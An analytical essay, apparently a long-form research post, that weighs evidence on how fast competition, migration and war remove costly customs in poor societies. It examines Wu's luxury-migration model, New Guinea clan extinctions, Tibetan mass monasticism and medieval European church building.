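Imitation can remove a practice much faster than differences in birth rates can, since people can drop a custom within a day. In the fourth century BC, for example, King Wu-Ling of Zhao ordered his men to replace their wide-sleeved long robes with nomad trousers so that they could fight on horseback. But a king facing cavalry can see the disadvantage of robes, while a villager will find it harder to judge whether a saint's feast is worth killing a pig for.

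Suppose families raise two surviving children on average, with ordinary chance variation, and giving the feast reduces that average by 2 per cent. An observer would need to compare about ten thousand families who gave the feast with ten thousand who did not to distinguish its effect clearly from chance. No villager could do this, and few historians can. If the feast reduced the average by 20 per cent, a hundred families of each kind would be enough. People are therefore likely to notice and abandon ruinous customs, but not mildly harmful ones.

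*Natural selection and cultural rates of change* (Rogers and Ehrlich, 2008) gives some support to this distinction. It compared features of Polynesian canoes that affect performance with symbolic features, such as decoration. The two sets changed at different rates in the same populations, and natural selection apparently slowed change in the functional ones. A badly designed hull soon puts the crew in danger, whereas a carving can take almost any form without making the canoe less safe. However, the study compared the form of the carvings, not how many days the islanders spent on them.

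Imitation can also protect a costly custom. Joseph Henrich's account of costly displays implies that people copy a belief more readily when its teachers sacrifice something for it, so the sacrifice may attract recruits. Neighbours can also penalise anyone who rejects a fashion, as in Wu's example of displays of wealth that help people find partners. If the penalty cancels the gain from the extra food that person keeps, s within the village is zero however poor the village becomes, and only competition with other villages can remove the fashion.

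### Why people might move towards luxury

Wu argues that peaceful migration was enough to provide this competition. He imagines many identical villages whose inhabitants can move freely but cannot trade. One village finds a better way to grow flowers, and outsiders move in to enjoy them until crowding makes life there no better than elsewhere. Since the villagers still have more flowers than anyone else, they must by then have less bread. Their deaths exceed their births, and continuing migration makes up the difference. Demographers call such a village a sink and the places around it sources.

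If the girls in one village start to ask their suitors for more flowers, the village's population at first shrinks, as in the isolated case. Once there is enough spare land to attract outsiders, they bring the methods and tastes of places that are rich in food, which dilutes the fashion. Hardly anyone leaves the flower village, so its ways do not spread. Wu calls this biased migration and thinks it works for tastes as well as techniques.

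When the revival village was isolated, its population fell by a fifth and everyone ended up eating as well as before. If its borders are open, outsiders will take up the spare land until the village is as crowded as its neighbours. Believers, who give a fifth of their effort to shrines, will then eat 11 per cent less than they need to keep up their numbers, as they did in the first year of the revival. The newcomers, who give a tenth, will hold steady. On the English figures, the believers would decline relative to the newcomers by 1.3 to 2.5 per cent per generation, the same rate as when a single family ignored the revival. Migration therefore brings in the defectors that an isolated village lacked, but they do not replace the believers any faster.

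The result also holds only if the believers let outsiders have the land and the outsiders' children don't take up devotion to the saint. Villagers who owned their fields could keep newcomers out or employ them as servants. If the newcomers' children join the procession, they replace the followers the custom loses through lower birth rates.

### A threshold for luxury

Wu's main concern is a different one, namely why better ways of making luxuries did not raise living standards century after century. For this he builds a model of two villages in which luxury productivity tends to grow faster than food productivity by a rate g, with random ups and downs in each village. Whenever one village gets ahead in luxuries, migrants from the other drag it back. Luxury per head grows without limit only if:

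g > (k/2)(βδ)^(1/3)(σ²)^(2/3)

Here β is the taste for luxury and δ is the strength of the population feedback, as in the two-sector model. The constant k is about 0.78, and σ is the size of the random variation in luxury productivity, which matters because migration can only select between places that differ.

Wu sets β at 0.5, δ at 0.1 and σ at 0.02, which gives a threshold of 0.78 per thousand a year. World population grew by about 1 per thousand a year between the invention of farming and the Industrial Revolution. In his model this implies that food productivity grew by about 0.5 per thousand. Luxury productivity could then have grown by up to 1.28 per thousand, about two and a half times as fast as food productivity, without a lasting rise in living standards.

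The value of δ is much too high. At 0.1 a year, a doubling of food per head would raise population growth by 7 percentage points a year, which is more than humans can manage. Wu's own simulations use a fifth of that value, which he says matches English data. The estimate by Bouscasse and colleagues is lower still, though it covers all income, not just food. This does limited damage to Wu's argument because his formula takes the cube root of δ, so these lower values reduce the threshold to between 0.3 and 0.5 per thousand. The cube root arises because villages become more different from each other when people are slow to move or respond, and this difference gives each migrant more influence.

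The threshold depends more heavily on σ. Halving σ cuts the threshold by 60 per cent, and there is little historical evidence on how much luxury productivity varied from place to place.

To test the idea in a less artificial setting, Wu simulated a hundred regions on a ten-by-ten grid, with each step standing for a decade. Food productivity grew by 0.5 per cent a decade and luxury productivity by 1 per cent. People moved to better-off neighbouring regions, at roughly 1 per cent a year if the neighbour was twice as rich. When migrants carried no techniques, average living standards rose about tenfold in ten thousand years. When migrants did carry techniques, there was no upward trend, and the richest region was never more than twice as well off as the poorest. There was also no upward trend when people were ten times more reluctant to move.

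In that version, immigrants' techniques replace the natives' even when the immigrants' are worse. Wu admits that this may describe a barbarian invasion but overstates the effect of peaceful migration, since natives do not forget how to make good pottery when a less skilled potter moves in. He ran a second version in which people adopt only better techniques. Living standards still levelled off, but only after rising for about 20,000 years, roughly twice as long as farming has existed. If peaceful learning was the rule, luxury should have been increasing throughout recorded history and should not yet have reached the ceiling that the model predicts.

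The formula also does not apply directly to values. Both of Wu's algebraic models hold β fixed, so migration selects for skill in making luxuries rather than desire for them. Wu says the results extend easily to culture, but a belief that a saint deserves a candle need not spread in the same way as a labour-saving technique.

### Towns that could not replace themselves

The best evidence for biased migration comes from towns. Wu uses figures from the historian Jan de Vries for Europe between 1500 and 1800, when deaths in towns usually exceeded births. In northern Europe from 1600 to 1650, the urban population grew by 0.32 per cent a year even though deaths exceeded births by 0.33 per cent, because migrants from the countryside added 0.65 per cent a year. After 1800, northern towns grew much faster while the excess of deaths over births increased. This is hard to reconcile with a simple Malthusian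 account, in which fast-growing towns should be prosperous and prosperous people should have more surviving children.

Wu also cites the geographer Ernst Georg Ravenstein, who used the 1881 census of England and Wales to compare the number of people living in each county with the number born there. Most industrial counties had gained people and most agricultural counties had lost them. By then, however, Britain was well into its industrial era.

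The figures show that many people moved from places with more births than deaths to places with more deaths than births. They are weaker evidence that luxury caused these differences, because crowded towns spread disease, which can kill even people who eat well. Wu addresses this by counting hygiene and safety at work as part of subsistence, but that makes a deadly town poor in subsistence by definition, whether or not its people have given up food for luxuries.

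The next step, in which migrants dilute the luxury culture of the place they move to, matters most for the dream-time argument. Towns seem to show the opposite. Country people moved into them in large numbers for three centuries, yet towns remained centres of manufacturing, commerce and fashion, so the newcomers evidently learned to live like townspeople. A way of life in which deaths exceed births can therefore persist as long as it keeps attracting recruits from places with a surplus of births.

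### The luxuries that should have disappeared

When selection is stronger than growth in Wu's model, luxury per head shrinks towards zero. Wu thinks this explains why people in ancient times had almost no luxuries. But he also estimates that some 90 per cent of what England produced before 1800 hardly affected births and deaths. And he accepts estimates that put average income at about 1,400 dollars in Roman Italy and 1,500 in Song China, at 1990 prices, compared with Maddison's figure of around 450 for most ancient societies. To stop luxury from disappearing in his simulations, he has to add a term that speeds up luxury innovation whenever luxuries become scarce.

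Near the end of the paper, Wu concedes that many luxuries appeal only to members of one culture. He calls these provincial, in contrast to universal luxuries such as comfort, which everyone wants. Outsiders will not move to a village to enjoy a feast for a saint they have never heard of, so biased migration leaves provincial luxuries "free to grow". Wu thinks this is why pre-industrial cultures were so diverse although most people everywhere were poor.

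Convents, temples, funerals and sacred days are nearly all provincial in this sense. If Wu is right, migration held back spending on tiled roofs and fine cloth, but not the religious and ceremonial spending that looks most like a non-adaptive value. He perhaps concedes a little too much, because a group that spends heavily on its own saint has fewer people on the same land. As the revival example showed, spare land attracts settlers whatever they think of the saint. A smaller population may also mean fewer soldiers.

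Wu himself calls the theory "a tautology". He defines luxury as whatever serves the individual at the expense of the group, so competition between groups must, by definition, work against it. Heying and Weinstein's claim that anything lasting is fit was true by definition in the same way. But only evidence about actual groups can show how quickly the competition works.

### Clans that died out in New Guinea

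The highlands of New Guinea provide some of the best evidence, because small farming groups fought one another there recently enough for anthropologists to record the results. Among the Mae Enga, about 35 per cent of men died from war-related causes, according to the anthropologist Mervyn Meggitt. Five of fourteen Mae Enga clans disappeared within fifty years.

In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (1995), Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used records of how often New Guinea groups died out to estimate how fast competition between groups could spread a custom that strengthened them. According to Turchin's summary in *The New Guinea Puzzle*, about 18 per cent of Mae Enga clans died out per 25-year generation. Across the New Guinea peoples with usable records, the rate ranged from 1.6 to 31.3 per cent, with a median of 16.7. Soltis and his colleagues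 inferred that even a single such custom would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way.

Calculating how clans replace one another gives a similar answer. If only clans with a costly practice died out, and the surviving clans, with or without it, filled the empty land in proportion to their numbers, s would equal the extinction rate. The practice would then fall from 50% of clans to 1% in about 630 years at the median extinction rate, and in about 7,100 years at the lowest.

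No custom is the sole cause of every defeat, so these times are minimums. If a practice raised a clan's risk of extinction from 18 to 20 per cent per generation, s would be only 2.4 per cent and the same decline would take about 4,700 years. Selection against any one custom can therefore be weak even when clans die out very often.

The word "extinction" also suggests more killing than usually took place. A defeated clan typically scattered, and most of its members joined other clans where they had relatives. The clan's customs disappeared if these members dropped them to fit in, but defeat could spread the customs if members kept them or persuaded their hosts to adopt them.

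Turchin, who studies how warfare produced large states, points out that clans are very small units. New Guinea has more than a thousand languages, so whole language groups must rarely have driven one another out. Most fighting took place between clans that spoke the same language. If these clans all held the same costly pig feast, the winners would keep holding it, and war between them would not remove it. Language is only a rough guide to custom, since neighbours who speak different languages can share a feast, but that would make war even less likely to remove it.

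Turchin traces the difference to terrain. Mountains and thick forest protect small groups from large conquests, in the Caucasus as well as New Guinea. On the Eurasian steppe, Iranian, Turkic and Mongolic speakers replaced one another over thousands of kilometres. A custom common to a whole people was therefore at much greater risk of being lost on the steppe than in a mountain valley, even if valley people fought more often.

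Different peoples can also live side by side without becoming alike. *Testing the cultural group selection hypothesis in Northern Ghana and Oaxaca* (2016) draws on fieldwork in these two regions, which both have many ethnic groups. It finds no support for the prediction that selection makes cultures more uniform, or for the idea that the cultural group is the unit that evolves. But fieldwork covers a short period and could easily miss a process that takes at least 500 years.

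### War and the spending of rulers

Levine and Modica (2013), in *Anti-Malthus*, doubt that migrants usually moved "into the arms of welcoming neighbors". They think institutions spread more often through invasion, missionaries and settlement of new territory. In their model, societies occupy plots of land and occasionally disrupt one another. The loser may adopt the winner's customs, or it may fall into disorder for a time and then adopt those of another society.

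The societies that last in this model are those that try to expand and have the most of what Levine and Modica call free resources. Free resources are the output left after people have received enough to live on and to keep them working, and after the state has met other claims, including transfer payments and what elites take for themselves. War favours the society that can direct the largest surplus of this kind towards state power.

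A smaller population can have a larger surplus. Levine and Modica compare a society that breeds until everyone is on the edge of starvation with a neighbour that makes couples acquire property before they marry. The neighbour has fewer people but can equip an army, while the first society has nothing to spare for weapons and its farmers cannot leave the fields to fight. Since a very small rich society would also lose, conflict favours a population of intermediate size. Competition between families can therefore make a custom that reduces births less common while competition between states makes it more common, so counting children is not enough to judge the custom.

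This does not mean that every custom that keeps population down is harmless to a group at war. The revival village has fewer people and more output per head, but the extra output consists of religious goods such as candles. It helps in war only if someone can redirect it to military use, for instance by moving masons from the church to the defensive walls.

Rulers' own luxuries face the same difficulty. Constant war should favour heavy taxation but work against royal tombs, because in this model whatever an elite absorbs comes out of free resources. A king who collected enough grain to build a tomb would be at a disadvantage against a rival who collected as much and spent it on soldiers.

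The pressure to drop a costly practice may ease once one state has beaten its rivals. In *Conflict, evolution, hegemony, and the power of the state*, Levine and Modica (2013) find that competition tends to produce a single dominant power when outsiders have little influence. In a simple example, that power has inefficiently high taxes, high pay for its officials and low welfare for its people. Their result concerns taxes and salaries, not monuments, but officials in such a society would have plenty to spend and few enemies to punish them for spending it badly. Ordinary people near subsistence would pay for this, possibly for centuries, without having chosen it.

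Another version of the paper by Levine and Modica predicts that such a power is most likely to fall to "fanatic bands", which put everything into fighting and ignore the rewards that would keep a normal society working. Costly practices that depended on the state might then last for a thousand years and end within a generation. The average s over the whole period would look small, even though the state had faced no rivals for nearly all of it and overwhelming ones at the end. Conquest does not always remove costly practices, either. The Khitans, a nomadic people who came to rule part of northern China, gave up much of their pastoral life and developed manufacturing there, and Wu thinks this made them easy for the next invaders to defeat.

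## Religious celibacy

Several poor societies kept lifelong religious celibacy for centuries, some of them on a very large scale. If competition near subsistence removes practices that leave people with fewer surviving children, celibacy should be among the first to disappear. A monk who keeps his vows has no children, whereas villagers who give food and labour to a shrine have only slightly fewer surviving children than they otherwise would.

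### How many people took vows

Tibet is the best-studied case. In *Tibetan Buddhism and Mass Monasticism*, Goldstein (2010) calls the system there "mass monasticism" because Tibetans tried to recruit very large numbers of monks and support them as celibates for life.

Scholars used to guess that about a quarter of Tibetan males were monks. *Comparing Historical Tibetan Population Estimates with the Monks and Nuns* (Ryavec and Bowman 2021) tests this guess using a list from archives in Lhasa. The list, probably from the eighteenth or nineteenth century, records 81,998 monks in 1,413 monasteries of Central Tibet. No count of the lay population survives, so Ryavec and Bowman estimated it from the area of likely farmland, the barley it could yield and the barley each person needed, which gave about 1.2 million people. They conclude that monks made up about 18 per cent of males and nuns about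 6 per cent of females, or 12 per cent of the whole population. The figure for monks may be too high. If the list and the estimate cover the same districts, 81,998 monks would be only 14 per cent of the males, and some of the monks around Lhasa had come from other regions or from Mongolia.

The great monasteries near Lhasa date from the fifteenth century. The government of the Dalai Lamas, which lasted from 1642 to 1959, wanted as many people as possible to study Buddhism. Tibetans therefore kept up mass monasticism for at least three centuries, or about thirteen generations.

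*Religious celibacy is linked to marriage and wealth transmission practices* (Šaffa, Sherbaji and Mace 2026) collects figures for other Buddhist countries from earlier studies. Up to 40 per cent of Mongolian men were monks in the early twentieth century, and nuns made up 19 per cent of the female population of Sama, a village in Nepal. In 1976 Thailand had 213,175 monks, only about 1 per cent of its males, and 10,529 nuns. Goldstein writes in *A History of Modern Tibet, Volume 4* that young men in Thailand may enter a monastery for a short time as a rite of passage, whereas Tibetan monks joined for life. Spending a few months as a monk did not reduce the number of children a man had. Buddhist monks have taken vows of celibacy since the religion began some 2,400 years ago, and China has had monasteries for more than 1,600 years.

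Medieval England had far fewer celibates. In a 1944 study cited by Ryavec and Bowman, the historian Josiah Russell estimated that people in religious occupations made up about 1.6 per cent of the population and at most 3 per cent of males. Monks and nuns lived in England from about 600 until Henry VIII closed the monasteries and convents in the 1530s. The Catholic Church has barred its western priests from marrying since the twelfth century.

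Monks also worked, so these numbers overstate the labour a society lost. Sera, a monastery outside Lhasa, had 9,224 monks by 1959, and only about a quarter of those in its philosophical colleges were studying. Others cooked or looked after the monastery's farms. Elsewhere in Tibet, monks lent grain at interest, painted and practised medicine. Laymen would otherwise have had to do much of this work.

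The loss of births was harder to make up, and its size depended on whether the monks' celibacy left women childless. If the women in Central Tibet who were not nuns had as many children as they would have had anyway, the society lost only the nuns' births, about 6 per cent. If one woman went childless for every monk, it lost about 18 per cent.

### A survey of Tibetan villages

In *Religious celibacy brings inclusive fitness benefits*, Micheletti, Ge and colleagues (2022) compared families that sent a son to a monastery with families that did not, to find out whether doing so leaves a family with fewer descendants. They studied a county of Gansu province in western China, where Tibetan villagers farm and herd yaks and sheep. Until recently, parents there often sent a son to the local monastery when he was between seven and ten years old. The Chinese government closed the monasteries in 1958.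 They reopened around 1980, and families soon began sending sons again.

In 2017 the researchers surveyed 530 households in 21 villages, asking the head of each about parents, siblings, spouses, children and grandchildren, and linked the answers into family trees. The households reported 268 living monks, about one in seven of all living males, and only five nuns. The researchers then compared numbers of children and grandchildren, adjusting for decade of birth, the number of yaks a household owned, its distance from the county town and, where relevant, numbers of siblings or children. After critics questioned the results, *Studying human culture with small datasets and evolutionary models* (Micheletti, Ge and colleagues, 2023) added further comparisons. The table combines the two papers. A ratio of 1 means a monk in the family made no difference.

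| Comparison | Ratio | 95% range | People compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children of men with a monk brother, against men with only lay brothers | 1.75 | 1.39 to 2.20 | 934 |
| The same, first-born men with one younger brother | 1.59 | 1.12 to 2.27 | 134 |
| Children of women with a monk brother, against women with only lay brothers | 1.11 | 0.68 to 1.81 | 174 |
| Children of women with a monk brother-in-law, against other women | 1.24 | 1.07 to 1.43 | 929 |
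| Grandchildren of men with a monk son, against other fathers | 1.15 | 1.04 to 1.27 | 2,269 |
| The same, fathers with at least two sons | 1.14 | 0.86 to 1.51 | 236 |

In the sample of 934 men, those with a monk brother had about as many children as only sons did. This suggests that a monk helped his brother mainly by leaving, which removed a competitor. If the monk's prestige or earnings had mattered much, his brother should have had more children than an only son. Monks' sisters gained little or nothing detectable, which fits this explanation because sons inherited the land and the herd. However, the range of estimates for sisters is so wide that a sizeable gain or loss remains possible.

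*Monks relax sibling competition over parental resources in Tibetan populations* (Zhou, Ge and colleagues, 2022), a companion study of the same villages, found that boys with an older brother were more likely to enter the monastery. First-born sons more often stayed at home and inherited, while men who moved in with their wives' families were generally younger sons. Men with a monk brother were also wealthier than men whose brothers were all laymen. Parents seem to have used the monastery as one of several ways to avoid splitting a farm. In the past, some Tibetan families also did this by having several brothers marry one wife.

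### Whether the family gained as much as it lost

In *No evidence that religious celibacy confers inclusive fitness benefits*, von Pein, Harper and Zietsch (2023) pointed out that a monk's family gains only if his brother has enough extra children to make up for those the monk gives up. Suppose two lay brothers would have two children each. If one becomes a monk and the other has 1.75 times as many children, the parents end up with 3.5 grandchildren through their sons instead of four. At a ratio of 1.59, which comes from families with one monk and one lay brother, they would have 3.2.

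Micheletti and colleagues replied that monks are usually younger brothers, who have fewer children than first-borns even if they remain laymen. Among laymen with a brother, first-borns averaged 1.08 children and younger brothers 0.45, or 1.53 for the pair. A first-born with 1.59 times the usual number would have 1.72, so the family would have about 12 per cent more children.

This reply depends heavily on the figure of 0.45, which is probably too low. The sample included men born as late as 2000, who were about 17 at the time of the survey. Younger brothers are nearer to that age than their elders, and many of them had presumably not finished having children, or even started. If they eventually have as many children as their older brothers, the family loses.

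Counting grandchildren avoids this problem in principle, because it includes the descendants of every son and daughter. In the first analysis, men with a monk son had 15 per cent more grandchildren than other fathers. But the other fathers included men with only daughters or only one son, who hardly ever have a monk son. Von Pein and colleagues suspected that these men had fewer grandchildren for reasons unrelated to monasteries, and asked for a comparison restricted to fathers of at least two sons. The estimate barely changed, at 14 per cent more grandchildren, but with only 236 men it was too imprecise to rule out anything from 14 per cent fewer to 51 per cent more.

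The most important comparison is therefore inconclusive. Micheletti and colleagues add that if parents have already chosen the best number of monks, families with and without a monk should do equally well. Either a gain or no difference would then fit their theory, and only a clear loss would count against it. The survey found no clear loss. This is informative because a family that gave up one of two sons and got nothing back would lose a large share of its grandchildren.

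Richer families may also have sent more sons. A household with a large herd could raise more children, and it might have a monk because it could afford the gifts and manage without a worker. The survey recorded wealth only in 2017, decades after many of the decisions, so it cannot show whether the wealth came before the decision to send a son. The state had distributed livestock by household size in the early 1980s, which limited inequality between families when the custom revived. Parents' reasons fit both poorer and richer families, since some sent a son because they were too poor to feed him and others because they wanted to keep a herd together. In the survey, owning more yaks was not associated with having significantly more children or grandchildren. That makes wealth a less likely source of bias, but it also weakens the idea that monks' brothers had more children because they were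 richer.

Families with monks may have differed in other ways. In a later study, *Having a monk in the family and all-cause mortality*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) followed 713 older Tibetans in the same area for seven years. After adjusting for wealth and education, they found that people with a monk in the household died at less than a third of the rate of the others. Only 54 people died, and such a large difference is hard to attribute to the monk alone. Healthier or better-connected households may have been more likely to have a monk. The households in which brothers had many children may also have been healthier or better connected.

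These villages are also an imperfect stand-in for a pre-industrial society. The state has limited families to three children since the late 1980s, and villagers now earn wages and receive government benefits. The limit probably reduced the differences between families, so brothers may have gained more in the past, but there are no comparable records from before 1958.

### Why it matters who decides

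Micheletti and colleagues also built a mathematical model of when celibacy serves a family's reproductive interests. The model uses inclusive fitness, which counts a person's reproductive success through relatives as well as through his own children, weighted by relatedness.

Suppose a boy who becomes a monk gives up three children. He would have shared half of his genes with each of them, but he shares only a quarter with a full brother's child, so his brothers must have more than six extra children between them before his own inclusive fitness rises. His parents are equally related to all their grandchildren, so they gain if the brothers have more than three extra children. If the brothers have four or five, his becoming a monk raises his parents' inclusive fitness but lowers his own.

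The village complicates this calculation. Farms and brides are limited, so the brothers' extra children partly replace children whom other villagers would have had, and some of those villagers are cousins. The monk's own unused place also goes to somebody in the village. In simplified form, the boy's inclusive fitness rises only if:

b(½ − k) > c(1 − k)

Here c is the number of children he forgoes and b is the number his brothers gain. The term k measures how closely he is related to the other villagers who compete for the same places, and it is smaller where men often move away. With k at zero and c at three, b must exceed six, as before. If k is 0.1, b must exceed 6.75, because some of the brothers' additional children now take places from the boy's other relatives. For the parents, the relatedness terms cancel, so b must still exceed only c, which is three here, however closely related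 the villagers are.

In this model, a monk's celibacy benefits his family only if it makes his own brothers more competitive, for instance because his share of the herd goes to a brother. If he merely leaves, his place could go to any man in the village, and most of them are not his brothers. The benefit also shrinks as monks become more common, since a man with a monk brother has no advantage over neighbours who also have one. The model therefore predicts that monks will remain a minority, but a considerably larger one when parents decide.

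Goldstein writes in *A History of Modern Tibet, Volume 4* that Tibetan parents placed the overwhelming majority of monks in monasteries as children, aged roughly seven to twelve, with little regard for the boys' wishes. A grown monk who wanted to leave faced public disapproval. The religious value behind the practice may have left the monk without descendants while serving the parents, who chose monastic life for him and who had children to raise in the same belief.

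von Pein and colleagues object that the survey showed only that brothers gain, whereas the model requires them to gain more than the monk loses. They also doubt that a model in which genes control the decision can explain a custom that people learn. Micheletti and colleagues answer that the model identifies whose interests a custom serves and does not describe how it spreads. That is a fair defence of the model, but it leaves open how parents would come to choose the right number of monks. Sample sizes in the hundreds cannot establish whether a monk son adds or removes grandchildren, and a Tibetan father had only his neighbours to go by. He could, however, see that two sons would have to split his herd.

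### Convents and seminaries in Europe

European families had similar reasons to keep an estate whole, and Micheletti and colleagues review several studies of how these families used the Church. In genealogies of the late medieval and early modern Portuguese nobility, Boone (1986) found that higher-ranking families directed more of their children into religious careers. Hill (1999) compared two French noble families and found that the lineage with more celibates was more likely to survive. According to Deady and colleagues (2006), families in nineteenth-century Ireland that sent a son to the seminary were larger, richer and more likely to own land than others.

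None of these studies shows that the parents or siblings of celibates had more descendants. The Irish result also illustrates why cause and effect are hard to separate in Gansu, since a family with land and many sons could both spare a priest and have plenty of grandchildren. In the United States today, by contrast, priests tend to come from large but poorer families.

Daughters posed a different problem because a bride's family had to provide a dowry. Šaffa and colleagues describe how competition for titled husbands drove up dowries among the European elite of this period, leading elite families to place many daughters in convents. These families lived far above subsistence, so they fall under Hanson's exception for comfortable elites. The unmarried daughters of Portuguese nobles are therefore weaker evidence against his argument than the celibate sons of Tibetan herders.

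The rich also left fewer descendants than one would expect even where they had no convents to send their children to. Clark and Hamilton's study of English wills had suggested that the rich outbred the poor. De la Croix, Schneider and Weisdorf (2019) dispute this in *Childlessness, Celibacy and Net Fertility in Pre-Industrial England*, which includes people who never married and couples who never had children. English elites were less likely than others to marry and more likely to be childless, and many died without descendants. After accounting for this, the paper finds that the lower classes reproduced as fast as the elite. The later published version finds that the middle class had the highest reproductive success.

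Celibacy in that study means staying single for any reason, and Protestant England had no monasteries. The result suggests what might have happened to nuns and monks if they had stayed at home. Some of the women in Portuguese convents would probably have stayed single anyway, so assuming that every nun would otherwise have had children overstates how many births the convents prevented. The result also weakens the idea that the rich could spread an expensive habit simply by having more children than everyone else.

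To see whether inheritance and marriage payments are associated with celibacy more generally, Šaffa and colleagues compared 352 societies, of which 51 had some form of lifelong religious celibacy. Celibacy was more common in monogamous societies and, less certainly, where families passed on land. Monks were more likely where the groom's family paid for the marriage, and nuns where the bride's family did. The evidence for these last two patterns is modest. The estimated probability that the effect is in the predicted direction is 93 per cent for monks and 76 per cent for nuns. The researchers also had to assume that a society had no celibates if ethnographers mentioned none.

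The researchers used language to measure common ancestry between cultures, and found that religion explained about twice as much of the variation in celibacy as ancestry did. Buddhist and Christian societies were especially likely to have celibates. Much of Africa had large marriage payments but no monks, perhaps because land was plentiful and herds could grow. Hindu families had costly dowries but no nunneries, though most castes may have adopted large dowries only late. Families can use a monastery to protect an inheritance only if their religion already has monasteries. Parents' interests alone do not explain why some religions have them.

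In Thailand, fewer men became monks in the 1960s, after the state made schooling compulsory and sons had more ways to earn a living without their parents' land. Micheletti and colleagues expect the same in Gansu as jobs in nearby towns make brothers less dependent on the herd. If a costly value survives because people are rich enough to afford it, growing wealth should have led more men to become monks, so religious celibacy in these cases looks more like a response to scarcity.

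### Orders that recruit

A celibate order does not need its members to have children as long as other people keep supplying recruits. In Central Tibet, the celibacy of monks and nuns reduced births by between 6 and 18 per cent. To keep the population steady, the remaining mothers each had to raise an average of 2.1 to 2.4 children to adulthood instead of two, which is well within what women can do. Most of these children grew up in lay families that honoured monks, and passed that respect on to their own children. If Henrich is right about costly displays, the monks' sacrifice may also have won converts outside their own families.

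In a Malthusian economy, lower birth rates also leave more land for everyone else by keeping the population smaller. If the English clergy reduced births by 1.6 per cent per generation, the estimates by Bouscasse and colleagues imply that average income would eventually have settled 8 to 16 per cent higher than without them. The laity could then have fed the clergy and still had more than before, provided that the clergy lived no better than anyone else, but bishops and abbots certainly lived better. England's population also adjusted so slowly that most of this gain would have taken centuries to arrive, and families would have benefited equally whether or not they gave children to the Church.

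The Shakers, by contrast, had no lay majority to draw on. This Protestant sect, which Ann Lee brought from England to America in 1774, required celibacy of every member. It grew by winning converts and taking in orphans. It had several thousand members by the mid-nineteenth century but has only a handful today. With 5,000 members who stayed for 25 years on average, the sect needed 200 lasting recruits a year to maintain its size. The population of the United States was doubling about every 25 years, so even at a constant size the Shakers' share of it would have halved in each generation.

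Shakers had to be celibate, so they could not have children and raise them in the faith, whereas a Tibetan mother could send one son to a monastery and teach the others to revere him. But the Shakers' decline is poor evidence about competition near subsistence, because they lived in a growing economy with rising wages and cheap land. The sect ran out of recruits because many of the orphans it raised left as adults, and people who might once have joined for security could find it elsewhere.

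### Why celibacy lasted

Slow selection could explain almost by itself why religious celibacy persisted in medieval England. Suppose that half the families in England in 600 were willing to give children to the Church, that this left them with 1.6 per cent fewer descendants per generation, and that children learned this willingness only from their parents. About a third of families would still have been willing when Henry VIII closed the monasteries more than nine hundred years later. A loss that small would be very hard to detect in medieval records, and a few converts in each generation would offset it.

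This explanation is not enough for Tibet, where families gave up too many descendants. If families with the custom lost 12 per cent of their descendants per generation and half of all families had it in 1642, only about a sixth would have had it by 1959. Yet Sera monastery, which traditionally housed about 5,500 monks, had over 9,000 by then. Either something made up for much of the loss, or so few families rejected the custom that selection had little to act on.

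The survey in Gansu supports the idea of a hidden benefit to the monk's family. Monks' brothers had more children, inheritance offers a plausible reason, and parents made the decision. But the benefit may have offset only part of the loss, and it came partly at the neighbours' expense, so it doesn't explain how the whole society could support so many monks. Society as a whole must have absorbed the rest of the loss, with mothers raising a few more children and nearly everyone sharing a religion that honoured monks. The mountains also kept most outsiders away. Henrich's mechanism could have added converts, but nobody has measured how many people became Buddhists because monks were celibate.

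If brothers' gains covered the whole loss, Tibetan celibacy was adaptive for the parents who imposed it, and this case does not count against Hanson's argument. If they covered only half, ordinary families had a net loss of several per cent of their descendants per generation for three centuries. We cannot tell from the evidence which is true. There is also no direct evidence of how poor Central Tibetans were, because Ryavec and Bowman's estimate assumes that the population was about as large as the barley could feed. Even so, a forecast that limits how much people in a poor society can give up for their customs would have to allow for about one adult in ten vowing to have no children, for at least thirteen generations.

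## Monumental building

Building temples, tombs and churches burdened a society by using its labour, rather than by reducing births as celibacy did. Ruins are a poor guide to this burden, because a society that devotes 1 per cent of its labour to building for three centuries can leave as much behind as one that devotes 10 per cent for thirty years. To measure the burden, we need the number of workers or the floor area built, and an estimate of the population that supported the work.

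### Church building from 700 to 1500

Medieval Europe has the best records. In *Church building and the economy during Europe's 'Age of the Cathedrals', 700–1500*, Buringh, Campbell and colleagues (2020) traced the construction of 1,695 churches in 1,144 settlements, from parish churches to cathedrals. They estimated how many square metres builders added in each period, counting enlargements as well as new churches, and divided the total by population.

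Building per head increased after 1000, grew rapidly in the twelfth century and stayed high in the thirteenth. It levelled off by 1300, then fell steeply as the Great Famine and the Black Death struck. It recovered only after 1400, mainly in the Low Countries. In Italy, building per head tripled between about 1060 and 1120, and after the Black Death it was roughly half its 1300 level. In England, it surged after the Norman Conquest.

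Buringh and colleagues also compared English church building with national output and earnings. Salvo and Weisdorf (2026), in *Holy Growth*, cite the study as showing that church construction closely tracked economic development. They apply the same idea to Italy, using digital maps to measure the floor area of more than 50,000 church buildings founded between 200 and 2000. The rate of building rose more than fivefold between the tenth and thirteenth centuries, then fell from about 1300 to 1425, starting well before the Black Death. A second wave of building ended with the plague of 1629 to 1631, and by the 1640s Italians began building less than half as much church floor area as in the 1620s.

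Between 1328 and 1861, a 1 per cent rise in Italy's long-run income per head was associated with about 1.7 per cent more new church floor area, for a given population. If costs rose in proportion to floor area, churches took a larger share of income when long-run income was higher. This gives some support to Hanson's link between wealth and costly values, and conflicts with Wu's model, in which luxuries take a fixed share of income. But after 1861, the association with long-run income was negative once Salvo and Weisdorf allowed for the upward trend in building.

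These studies measure when people built more or less, but not what share of the economy went into churches. Rijpma, Buringh and colleagues say in a 2017 working-paper version that it is debatable whether so much building helped or burdened a poor economy.

### What share of the economy went into churches?

Estimates of the cost vary more than fortyfold, partly because they measure different things. Some include only the men who did the building, while others also include everyone who depended on them or use a modern price for the finished churches.

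The historian H. Thomas Johnson used the detailed accounts of Westminster Abbey to estimate the labour that went into 26 English cathedrals and some seventy other large churches. His estimate was an average of no more than 1,315 workers a year between 1100 and 1400, or less than half a per cent of adult men. It leaves out nearly all of England's parish churches, which numbered 8,500 to 9,000 by 1200, according to *Military and Ecclesiastical Building* (Jones 2020).

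Owen (1989), in *The economic legacy of gothic cathedral building*, adapts Johnson's figure to northern France. Builders there put up 80 cathedrals and nearly 500 other great churches between 1170 and 1270, about six times as many as Johnson lists, in a third of the time. That implies eighteen times as much labour a year, from a French population about four times England's. Owen concludes that at least 2.5 per cent of adult men in northern France worked on churches in the early thirteenth century, but admits that her assumptions are "rather heroic".

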